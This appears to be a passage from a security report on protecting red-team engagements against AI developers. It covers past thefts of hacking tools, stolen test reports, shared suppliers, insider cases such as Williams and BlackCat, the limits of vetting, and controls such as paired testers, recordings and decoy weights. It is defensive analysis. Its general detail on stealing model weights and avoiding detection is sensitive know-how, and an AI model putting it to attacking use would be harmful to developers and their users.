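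The theft of the NSA's tools shows that a known flaw can still do great harm. In 2016, an unidentified group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing the agency's hacking tools. In April 2017, it released EternalBlue, which exploited a flaw in Windows. Microsoft had issued a fix a month earlier, so the flaw was no longer a zero-day. North Korean hackers still used EternalBlue in May to spread WannaCry, which locked computers around the world, and Russian military hackers used it in June in the even more destructive NotPetya attack. *FireEye Hacked* (Schneier, 2020) repeats an estimate that attacks with the NSA's stolen tools cost more than $10 billion. Computers with Microsoft's fix were protected against EternalBlue in both attacks, although Picus Security attributes the harm to zero-days.

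A better explanation is that FireEye's tools gave thieves little they couldn't get elsewhere. EternalBlue reliably took over Windows computers without anyone clicking on anything, and nothing comparable was public at the time. FireEye's tools mostly did what public tools already did. The SVR was using Cobalt Strike in the SolarWinds campaign, so it had little need for FireEye's equivalent. The absence of zero-days also limited the damage, but a firm shouldn't assume that its tools are safe to lose just because a fix exists for every flaw they exploit.

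### What a leading commercial team worked with

The theft also gave outsiders a rare look at a leading commercial team's tools. Picus Security examined what was known about 60 of them. About 26 were public, 24 were FireEye's own but used known techniques, and it couldn't identify the other 10. Bishop Fox, a rival testing firm, thought most were public projects or modified versions of them. These findings fit Joyce's view that persistence matters more than zero-days on large corporate networks, and they suggest that a good commercial team in 2020 was far from having a state's arsenal. Schneier similarly contrasts the US government's purpose-made weapons with FireEye's tools, which imitated malware the company had seen in other people's attacks.

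The evidence has limits. Bishop Fox and Picus both relied on the detection rules that FireEye published, so neither is an independent check on the company's description. FireEye said the intruders accessed "certain" tools, which may not have been all of them. A team can also buy or find a zero-day for a single test without adding it to its permanent collection. And the list is weak evidence of skill, because two testers with the same public tool can differ greatly in how long they stay hidden.

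The picture may also be out of date. A firm that uses AI models to look for flaws might now have several zero-days that it hasn't yet reported, and a thief who broke in before it did would get all of them. Spies can also use AI testing tools without stealing them from a red team. Jones (2026), in *Agentic pen-testing tool employed in multiple espionage campaigns around the globe*, reports that attackers are increasingly using Artex and other frameworks to automate and speed up their work.

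### Other thefts

In 2015, Kaspersky discovered intruders in its network. It said they had used up to three zero-days and looked for information about its new products and its investigations of advanced hacking groups. If a spy agency learns which of its operations a security company has detected, it can change its methods before the company publishes anything.

A month later, a hacker published about 400 gigabytes of data from Hacking Team, an Italian spyware maker. The data included emails, source code and zero-days in Flash, then a common browser plug-in. Criminals were exploiting one of these flaws within days, before most people could install a fix. Someone using the name Phineas Fisher claimed responsibility and described working alone. If that is true, a firm with a stock of exploits has to fear skilled individuals as well as states.

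Attackers also approach researchers directly. In January 2021, Google reported that North Korean hackers had posed as security researchers on social media, offered to collaborate and sent their targets a programming project containing malware. Some researchers' computers were infected just by visiting the hackers' blog, even though their browsers and operating systems were up to date. Testers are easy to approach this way because examining strangers' code is part of their job.

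Personal details make such approaches easier. According to Techzine's *HackerOne hit by data breach via third-party partner*, thieves who broke into a benefits supplier obtained data on 287 employees of HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties. The data included home addresses and, in some cases, information about relatives.

Leaving the tests to a government would not remove the risk of theft. In the Shadow Brokers case, the NSA lost tools that it had every reason to protect, and the public still doesn't know how. Losing an agency's tools can also do more damage than losing a firm's, because the agency's tools are better. The case doesn't show that agencies lose secrets more often than firms do, since outsiders can't count the secrets that agencies have kept. But a developer can't assume that an agency would protect a report on the developer's weaknesses from theft.

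### Why a test report may be worth more than the tools

FireEye's intruder seems to have wanted information about clients more than it wanted tools. FireEye said in an 8 December filing to the US financial regulator that the attacker "primarily sought information related to certain government customers" (reproduced in Board Cybersecurity, 2020). At that point, it had seen no evidence that the attacker had taken data from the main systems holding client information from its investigations and consulting. That statement doesn't cover copies elsewhere, such as in emails or on a tester's laptop.

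A red team's report on an AI developer would help a thief more than a stolen tool, which still leaves the thief to find a way to the target's secrets. The report would contain a map of the network, a route to the weights that had worked at least once, and a list of the steps that the defenders missed. It might also list weaknesses that the testers noticed but had no time to exploit, as Gekker and colleagues recommend doing. In the earlier example, six testers spent 1.4 person-years finding the route to the weights. A thief could get it by breaking into the testing firm, which may be much easier to enter than the developer.

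The report becomes less useful to a thief as the developer makes repairs, though some parts stay useful longer than others. A stolen password is useless once the developer changes it, which takes minutes. Separating the developer's network from its landlord's might take a year, and a thief could use the route between them until then. The map may stay roughly accurate even longer.

There seems to be no public case of a spy stealing a red team's report on an AI developer. The closest recent parallel is a theft from F5, an American company whose equipment manages and protects traffic to other companies' applications. According to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, the thieves took source code, internal documents on undisclosed flaws and some customers' configuration data, and the theft was blamed on a China-based espionage group. F5 was still working on those flaws, according to INCIBE's *Data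 breach on the BIG-IP platform of technology company F5*, so the thieves had a list of weaknesses that customers couldn't yet fix. CISA warned that the source code could give the attackers a technical advantage, according to Lockheed Martin's notice to suppliers, *Mitigate Risk of Compromise on F5 Devices* (2025). Investigators found no sign that the thieves had altered F5's products.

SiliconANGLE's *F5 says nation-state actor breached internal systems, stole BIG-IP development files* (2025) reports that F5 detected the intrusion on 9 August 2025 and disclosed it on 15 October. The Justice Department had approved a delay in disclosure, but during those 67 days the thieves may have known more about customers' risks than most customers did.

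### When several developers share a firm

Few firms can test AI developers at a high level, so several developers may hire the same one. Antena 3's *Un mic startup israelian, în centrul incidentelor*, a Romanian summary of a CNBC report, puts Irregular's staff at about 35. Constantin reported that the firm's misconfigured tests in 2026 affected four developers at once. This was an accident, but a thief who got into a shared supplier could likewise reach several developers' secrets. OpenAI and Anthropic kept working with Irregular, according to Globes' *Israeli AI testing startup makes CNBC headlines*. They may have been satisfied with the repair or had few alternatives.

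To see how sharing changes the risk, suppose five developers each order one test a year, and each testing firm has an independent 2% chance per year of losing all its files to a spy.

| Arrangement | Chance that at least one developer is exposed | Chance that all five are exposed | Average number exposed per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| One firm tests all five | 2% | 2% | 0.10 |
| Five firms test one each | 9.6% | almost 0 | 0.10 |
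| Three firms rotate and keep all their files | 5.9% | 5.9% | 0.29 |
| Three firms rotate and delete old files | 5.9% | almost 0 | 0.10 |

If all the developers share one firm, the average number exposed stays the same, but a single breach exposes all their files at once. A spy who needs only one leading developer's weights would prefer five separate firms, because they offer five chances to get in. The third row shows the exposure after three years of rotation, when every firm has tested every developer. Rotation nearly triples the average exposure by then unless the firms delete their old files.

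In reality, the 2% would not stay the same. A firm with files on five developers would attract more determined thieves than a firm with files on one, although it could also afford better security.

The firms may also share suppliers. Underhill (2026), in *Klue Breach Exposes Salesforce Data at Cybersecurity Firms*, reports that a single breach at Klue, a market-research supplier, exposed data from several security companies' sales systems. A spy could learn from a red-team firm's sales records which developers have ordered tests and when the reports are due.

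### Protecting the files

If the developer holds all the files, as it might already do to prevent copying, a thief who breaks into the firm will find little. But the developer has to keep the files off the network they describe, or an intruder there could learn from them how to reach the weights. It could use an offline computer in a locked room, though its engineers would have to walk there each time they needed to look up a repair. Without the files, the firm would also find it harder to apply what it learned at one client to the next.

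If the firm keeps copies, the contract can set a date for deleting them. The date should fall after the retest, because the testers need the record of their original route to check the repairs. Deleting the logs early can hurt the firm if another tenant of the data centre sues it two years later. The firm could instead keep an encrypted archive and leave the key with an outside lawyer rather than the developer, which might be its opponent in that lawsuit.

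Separate computers and accounts for each client limit what one break-in can expose. Help Net Security's *ShinyHunters taunts ReliaQuest after its own employee falls for social engineering attack* (2026) describes how a caller posing as a colleague persuaded an employee of the security company ReliaQuest to enter a password on a fake page and approve the login. The attackers reached a dashboard of the company's applications. ReliaQuest says they couldn't open any of them, because the applications accept only devices the company already trusts. The attackers claimed a bigger success, but their screenshots appear to show only the login account.

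A red-team firm could apply the same rule to each developer's files, so that a laptop used for one developer can't open another developer's files. This is expensive, because six testers who each work for five developers would need 30 laptops.

Security firms can use decoys to detect theft. According to Security.NL's *Cybercriminelen claimen aanval op securitybedrijf Resecurity*, hackers claimed to have stolen client information from the security company Resecurity, which replied that they had taken invented data from a trap. Outsiders can't easily tell who is right. A red-team firm could store a false report that leads to a closely watched machine on the developer's network, so that anyone who followed it would set off an alarm. The firm's staff would need to know which reports were false.

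### Tools that are safer to lose

A firm can build a separate copy of each tool for each client that runs only on that client's machines and stops working when the contract ends. A thief can do little with the finished program but could remove these restrictions with the source code, so the firm should keep the code on a separate system. The restrictions may also disrupt a test, for instance if the client renames its machines and the tool stops running.

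The firm can also write detection rules for each of its tools before any are stolen. FireEye published its rules a week or two after the first alert, but a firm with rules ready could publish them the same day. Until then, it has to keep the rules secret, because a client's defenders could use them to catch the testers. Detection rules don't fix the flaws that zero-day exploits use, so the firm shouldn't keep any zero-day exploits after a test.

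The client also needs protection from the red team's tools. In March 2026, criminals published a tampered version of Trivy, a popular software vulnerability scanner. Help Net Security's *153GB of stolen credentials surface after LiteLLM supply chain attack* (2026) explains that LiteLLM, a program for routing requests to AI models, installed it automatically. This let the criminals steal the tokens for publishing LiteLLM and release two malicious versions. In about 40 minutes, those versions collected passwords and keys that researchers later traced to 2,488 corporate domains, though a leaked key doesn't prove that anyone used it. A red team's tools often have similarly wide access. The developer can have a few people outside the defending team inspect the tools first, but this delays the test and lets more people know about it.

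None of these measures helps much if the firm keeps quiet about a theft, which it has a reason to do because bad news about its own security drives away clients and investors. Fortune reported that FireEye's shares fell by as much as 10% in after-hours trading on the day it announced its theft. The contract should therefore require the firm to tell the developer about even a suspected break-in within a day, so that the developer can close the attack route described in the red team's report before the thief tries it.

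## Vetting red-team staff as an insider risk

Separate computers and encrypted archives protect a red-team firm's files from outsiders, but they do little against a thief who works there. Insider risk is the danger that a person with legitimate access steals, sabotages or leaks. Testers are unusual because behaviour that would expose another employee is part of their job. A tester who copies a developer's source code at two in the morning may have the client's written permission, while an accountant who did so would have no innocent explanation. The tester has also learned to avoid notice, and she finds the client's weakest points during the test. If the defenders spot her, the few managers who know about the exercise may assume she is following the plan and let her continue.

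There seems to be no public case of a tester robbing a client under cover of a red-team exercise. The nearest evidence comes from people in related jobs.

### Peter Williams and Trenchant

Peter Williams had the kind of background that some red-team firms advertise. Uren (2025) reports that he worked for the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), Australia's counterpart to the NSA, from around 2007 to the mid-2010s. He then joined Linchpin Labs, which became part of Trenchant, a unit of the American defence contractor L3Harris. Trenchant sells exploits to the American government and its allies, so it is not a red-team firm, but the two kinds of company need similar skills.

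In April 2022, Williams used the name John Taylor to contact Operation Zero, a Russian exploit broker, according to Zetter Zero Day's *The Sad Decline of Trenchant Exec Who Had Everything*, which draws on court filings. Over three years, he agreed to sell the broker eight tools belonging to his employer, Trenchant, for more than $4 million, and he collected about $1.3 million. Trenchant paid him more than $2.25 million in the same period. He told the court that he had suffered from depression and burnout, while prosecutors blamed a taste for luxury.

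Trenchant kept its code on a network with no internet connection, but Williams had "super user" access, which let him see all the data and activity logs there. Zetter Zero Day's *Former Trenchant Exec Sold Stolen Code to Russian Buyer* (2025) describes how he copied the tools onto a portable hard drive at the company's offices in Washington and Sydney. He removed anything that pointed to him or Trenchant before sending the tools to the broker.

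In October 2024, the FBI told Trenchant that a foreign broker had some of its code. Williams became general manager that month and oversaw the internal inquiry. The inquiry found no breach of the secure network, except that a former employee had improperly gone online from an isolated device. Trenchant later fired a developer whom it suspected of stealing exploits for the Chrome browser. He denied it, saying he had worked only on iPhones and had no access to Chrome exploits. The company could have checked this claim in its access records.

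Williams sold another tool in June 2025, while the FBI was investigating. In July, he told FBI agents that the most likely method of theft was copying files onto a phone or external drive, which was close to what he had done. They confronted him in August with his contracts and payment receipts, and he confessed. In February 2026, a judge sentenced him to 87 months in prison for stealing trade secrets, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*. The court later ordered him to pay $10 million to Trenchant and L3Harris, according to Zetter Zero Day's *Trenchant Exec Who Sold Zero Days to Russian Buyer Ordered to Pay*.

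ASD almost certainly vetted Williams when he worked there. Greene reports in *Peter Williams* that the agency declined to say whether he still held a clearance. His lawyer argued that the tools were "commercial products", not classified, so his job may not have required one. But a background check when he joined the business in 2016 could not have revealed his crime, because his first known sale came about six years later.

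### The BlackCat insiders

Angelo Martino negotiated with criminals for the companies they were blackmailing. From April 2023, he also secretly worked for BlackCat, a group that supplied ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. He sold BlackCat his clients' negotiating positions and insurance limits, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Florida Man Working as a Ransomware Negotiator Pleads Guilty*. BlackCat could then work out how much each client could pay.

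He betrayed five clients in this way, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Florida Ransomware Negotiator Who Extorted and Attacked Multiple U.S. Victims Sentenced*. He also attacked other companies with Kevin Martin and Ryan Goldberg. CyberScoop identifies Martin as a ransom negotiator at DigitalMint and Goldberg as a Sygnia manager who handled the response to clients' break-ins. One victim paid them about $1.2 million. According to the department's *Two Americans Who Attacked Multiple U.S. Victims Using ALPHV BlackCat Ransomware Sentenced*, BlackCat's administrators took 20% and the men divided the rest, which comes to about $320,000 each.

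Goldberg fled, and the FBI tracked him through ten countries. He and Kevin Martin were each sentenced to four years in prison in spring 2026. In July, Martino was sentenced to 70 months. There is no public sign that any of them held a clearance, and it is unclear why investigators first suspected them.

Martino's clients, like a tester's, had told him exactly what their attackers wanted to know. Martino's employer hired Kevin Martin after the conspiracy had begun. It is unclear whether Kevin Martin had already joined, but a criminal-records check would not have revealed the conspiracy because the police had not yet caught anyone.

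### Contractors with current clearances

Several NSA contractors have taken secrets while holding clearances. Edward Snowden administered computer systems at an NSA site in Hawaii, first for Dell and then for Booz Allen Hamilton. In 2013, he gave journalists a large collection of secret documents and identified himself a few days after the first articles appeared. American prosecutors charged him with theft and disclosing defence and intelligence information, but he has lived in Russia since then and has never stood trial.

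Harold Martin, who has no connection to the BlackCat case, worked for at least seven contractors and spent some time in TAO, the NSA's hacking unit. From the late 1990s until 2016, he took home an enormous amount of classified material. Someone used a Twitter account linked to him to send odd messages to staff at Kaspersky, which reportedly alerted the NSA, and investigators later searched his house. Prosecutors didn't show that he had passed anything on. He pleaded guilty to keeping defence information and was sentenced to nine years in prison.

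Reality Winner had recently left the US Air Force when she joined a contractor at the NSA in February 2017. According to the *Government's Sentencing Memorandum*, she held a top-secret clearance with access to intelligence sources and methods in both jobs. Within months, she printed a classified report and mailed it to a news outlet. When the outlet asked officials about the document, an audit showed that six people had printed it and that one of them, Winner, had emailed the outlet from her work computer. She was sentenced to 63 months in prison.

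| Person | Government vetting | What made the betrayal possible | How it came to light | Sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Williams | Cleared in the past, later status unknown | Full access to the secure network | Code turned up with a foreign broker | 87 months |
| Martino | None known | Clients' confidential plans | Unclear | 70 months |
| Goldberg and Kevin Martin | None known | Professional skills | Unclear | 48 months each |
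| Snowden | Currently cleared | Administrator's access | He identified himself | No trial |
| Harold Martin | Currently cleared | Posts at several agencies | Messages to outsiders | 9 years |
| Winner | Currently cleared | Access to intelligence reports | Printing records | 63 months |

These cases show that people can pass government vetting and then steal for years. Winner was caught fastest, partly because the agency had recorded who printed the document. The cases can't show whether people with clearances are more or less trustworthy than others, because nobody knows how many insiders have escaped detection and many cleared staff never betray anyone.

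The motives also varied. Debt or greed might have been a warning sign in some of the men who sold secrets, but Snowden and Winner acted out of political conviction, and Harold Martin's reasons remain disputed. A screening programme that looked mainly for money trouble would have missed all three.

### What the government checks and what an employer may check

An American security clearance investigation begins with a long questionnaire about the applicant's homes, jobs, relatives, foreign contacts, finances, drug use and criminal record. Investigators compare the answers with official records and interview people who know the applicant. Officials then judge the results under 13 headings, one of which covers finances, including unexplained wealth.

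A private employer can learn much less than the government can. American law lets the employer order a background report if the candidate agrees in writing, but the employer must give her a copy before rejecting her because of it. State law may limit the use of credit reports and old criminal records.

| Subject | Government investigators | Private employer in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal record | Police and court records, including many that are closed to the public | Mostly public court records, within state limits |
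| Money | Debts, taxes and unexplained wealth | Credit report, where state law allows it |
| Foreign ties | Relatives, contacts and travel, compared with intelligence files | Mostly what the candidate volunteers |
| Mental health | Limited questions | No medical questions before a job offer |
| Lie detector | Required by some agencies, including the NSA | Illegal in most cases |

In Britain, an ordinary employer can ask for a basic criminal-record certificate, which omits convictions old enough for the law to treat as spent. Data protection law also requires the employer to have a good reason for any personal data it collects.

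Neither country generally lets a private employer read a candidate's vetting file. If an American firm has a facility clearance and wants to give a candidate classified work, its security officer can look up whether the government considers her eligible. The officer can also check that her questionnaire is complete, but may not use her answers for anything else. A firm without a facility clearance can't look her up at all, so it may never learn that an agency withdrew her clearance, especially if the agency will confirm only her dates of employment.

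A candidate can request her own file and offer to show it to the firm. The firm should hesitate to demand this, because the file may contain medical and family details that employment law forbids employers to ask about. The firm can still ask former colleagues about her, check that she worked where she claims, and look for signs that she has sold exploits or worked for an intrusion vendor.

The adapted vetting that Gekker and colleagues propose could let developers and their contractors lawfully use some government checks. Those checks would probably have helped with a candidate who was hiding a foreign handler, but less with someone like Williams, whose contacts with the broker began years after he was hired and took place under a false name.

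### Foreign nationals and false identities

A developer worried about foreign spies might ask for a team made up only of American citizens, but an American firm that agreed could break the law. Employers with four or more staff generally may not reject permanent residents or refugees because they are not citizens. The law makes an exception where another law or a government contract requires citizenship, but a private client's preference isn't enough.

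Citizenship is also a poor guide to loyalty. Williams came from one of America's closest allies, while Snowden, Harold Martin and Winner were all Americans. But a foreign candidate's past can be harder to check, because the records may be incomplete or out of reach, and a hostile government could give its own agent a clean police certificate.

A background check is useless if the applicant is using someone else's identity. In July 2024, the security-training company KnowBe4 disclosed that it had hired a North Korean as a software engineer. He had used an American's stolen identity and a photograph altered with AI, and had passed four video interviews. He also passed the background check, because the records were genuine but belonged to the American. The company caught him when malware began loading on his new laptop.

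A red-team firm can make this harder by meeting each new tester in person, comparing their face with official identity documents and handing over the laptop at the meeting. The client should repeat the identity check when the testers arrive. It should also forbid the firm from substituting subcontractors without approval, because the firm's checks on employees don't cover a freelancer whom nobody has met.

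### How much risk screening removes

Even a fairly good screening process leaves some risk, because disloyal testers are rare and the process makes mistakes. No one seems to have published a rate of disloyalty among testers, so the numbers here are invented. Suppose that 1 candidate in 500 is a real risk, and that screening flags 60% of the real risks and, by mistake, 5% of everyone else. For 100,000 candidates, the results would be:

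| | Real risks | Everyone else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 120 | 4,990 | 5,110 |
| Passed | 80 | 94,810 | 94,890 |
| Total | 200 | 99,800 | 100,000 |

Only 120 of the 5,110 flagged candidates, about 2%, are real risks. Among those who pass, about 1 in 1,190 is still a risk.

If a firm employs 200 testers who all passed screening, the chance that at least one is a risk is 1 − (1 − 1/1,190)²⁰⁰, or about 15%, compared with 33% without screening. This reduction of more than half may well justify the cost of screening. A process that caught 90% of the real risks, with the same false-alarm rate, would reduce the chance to about 4%.

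The developer's risk depends on how many people at the red-team firm can reach its secrets. If only the six testers on the developer's job have access, the chance that at least one is a risk is about 0.5%. That chance rises to nearly 15% if all 200 people can open the developer's files, so limiting access inside the firm could help more than a better background check.

Screening can also flag honest people. When hiring, the firm might tolerate wrongly rejecting one good candidate in 20. If it repeated the screening on its 200 existing testers, it would expect to flag about ten honest people, even though none of the 200 might be disloyal. A firm that treated every flag as proof would soon lose good staff, and could make the kind of mistake that Trenchant's fired developer says his employer made.

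The calculation also treats each person as either a risk or not on the day of the check, but someone who passes can become a risk later. Repeating the check can catch some of these people, though someone who deceived the first investigator may well deceive the second in the same way.

### Controls that still work if vetting fails

The developer needs precautions that would limit the damage even if a tester had passed every check and intended to steal from it. Some of the usual precautions are poorly suited to red teams. Hurel and colleagues' principles for outside evaluators include least privilege, which means giving people only the access their task requires. But a red team's task is to gain access that nobody gave it, so the developer can limit the access the team starts with but not all the access it gains later.

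One control is to have testers work in pairs at dangerous moments, such as when they first reach the servers that hold the weights. If 1 tester in 1,190 is a risk and the risks are independent, only about 1 pair in 1.4 million would have two disloyal members. But the BlackCat case shows that disloyal colleagues can find one another. The second person should therefore work for the client or another firm, though this isn't foolproof, since Goldberg and Kevin Martin worked for different employers.

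Pairing testers reduces how much work a team can do. In the earlier comparison, six testers working for twelve weeks had a 57% chance of success against weak defences. If they always worked in pairs and each pair achieved only as much as one person, the chance would fall to about 35%. If they paired up for only a quarter of the work, it would be about 53%. A firm can therefore use pairs to watch the riskiest steps without greatly reducing the test's chance of success.

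Recording every session reduces realism less because the defenders don't need to know about it. The recordings should go straight to storage that neither the testers nor their managers can alter, since Williams could see the logs that might have exposed him. Six people working 40 hours a week for twelve weeks produce 2,880 hours of recordings, and nobody will watch all of them. A reviewer who watched a random 5% would need 144 hours and probably miss a single theft. Software can search the rest for unusual copying, and a complete record makes it much easier to trace a leak later, as the printing records did in Winner's case.

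Client-owned machines help prevent copying if the client disables their USB ports and keeps personal phones out of the room. These measures would have hindered the method Williams used, provided he couldn't switch them off. A tester could still take photographs with a hidden camera.

Using the machines makes the tests somewhat less realistic because testers can't use their familiar tools until the client approves them. Defenders may also recognise traffic from a company laptop. Testers can avoid this by connecting through rented servers outside the developer's network, as a real attacker might, while the client still records what happens on the laptop.

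The testers can steal a decoy instead of the weights, such as a file of random numbers that is as large as the weights and as hard to compress. The decoy should have the same access rules as the weights, or the test will only show that the testers can steal a less protected file. Anyone who gains full control of the server may also be able to read the real weights. To reduce this risk, the developer can encrypt the weights and store the key elsewhere, or put the decoy on a copy of the server. Using a copy is safer but may miss a mistake that exists only on the original.

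Before removing any data, testers should tell the client's control group which file they will take, where they will send it and when. The defenders don't need this notice, so the exercise can stay secret from them. The control group has to treat any removal without notice as a real theft. Without this rule, a disloyal tester could keep a private copy and claim it was part of the exercise.

Every account and program that the testers create should stop working on a fixed date, or earlier if a tester leaves the team, so that removal doesn't depend on someone remembering to do it. This makes the test slightly less realistic, since a foreign service would want its access to last for years. To learn whether its defenders would find an old backdoor, the developer can leave in place a harmless program that sends a signal but accepts no commands.

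If something leaks, neither the firm's managers nor the testers who had access should run the investigation. At Trenchant, the investigator reported to the person who had committed the theft. The contract can name an outside investigator in advance and require the firm to hand over its records.

None of these controls can make a tester forget a route into the developer's systems. The firm could limit how many people know the whole route by having one group break in and another start from access that the developer has granted. But the second group may then miss a weakness that is visible only from the path the first one took. Repairing the route protects the developer more, because the information is then worth little if a tester sells it.
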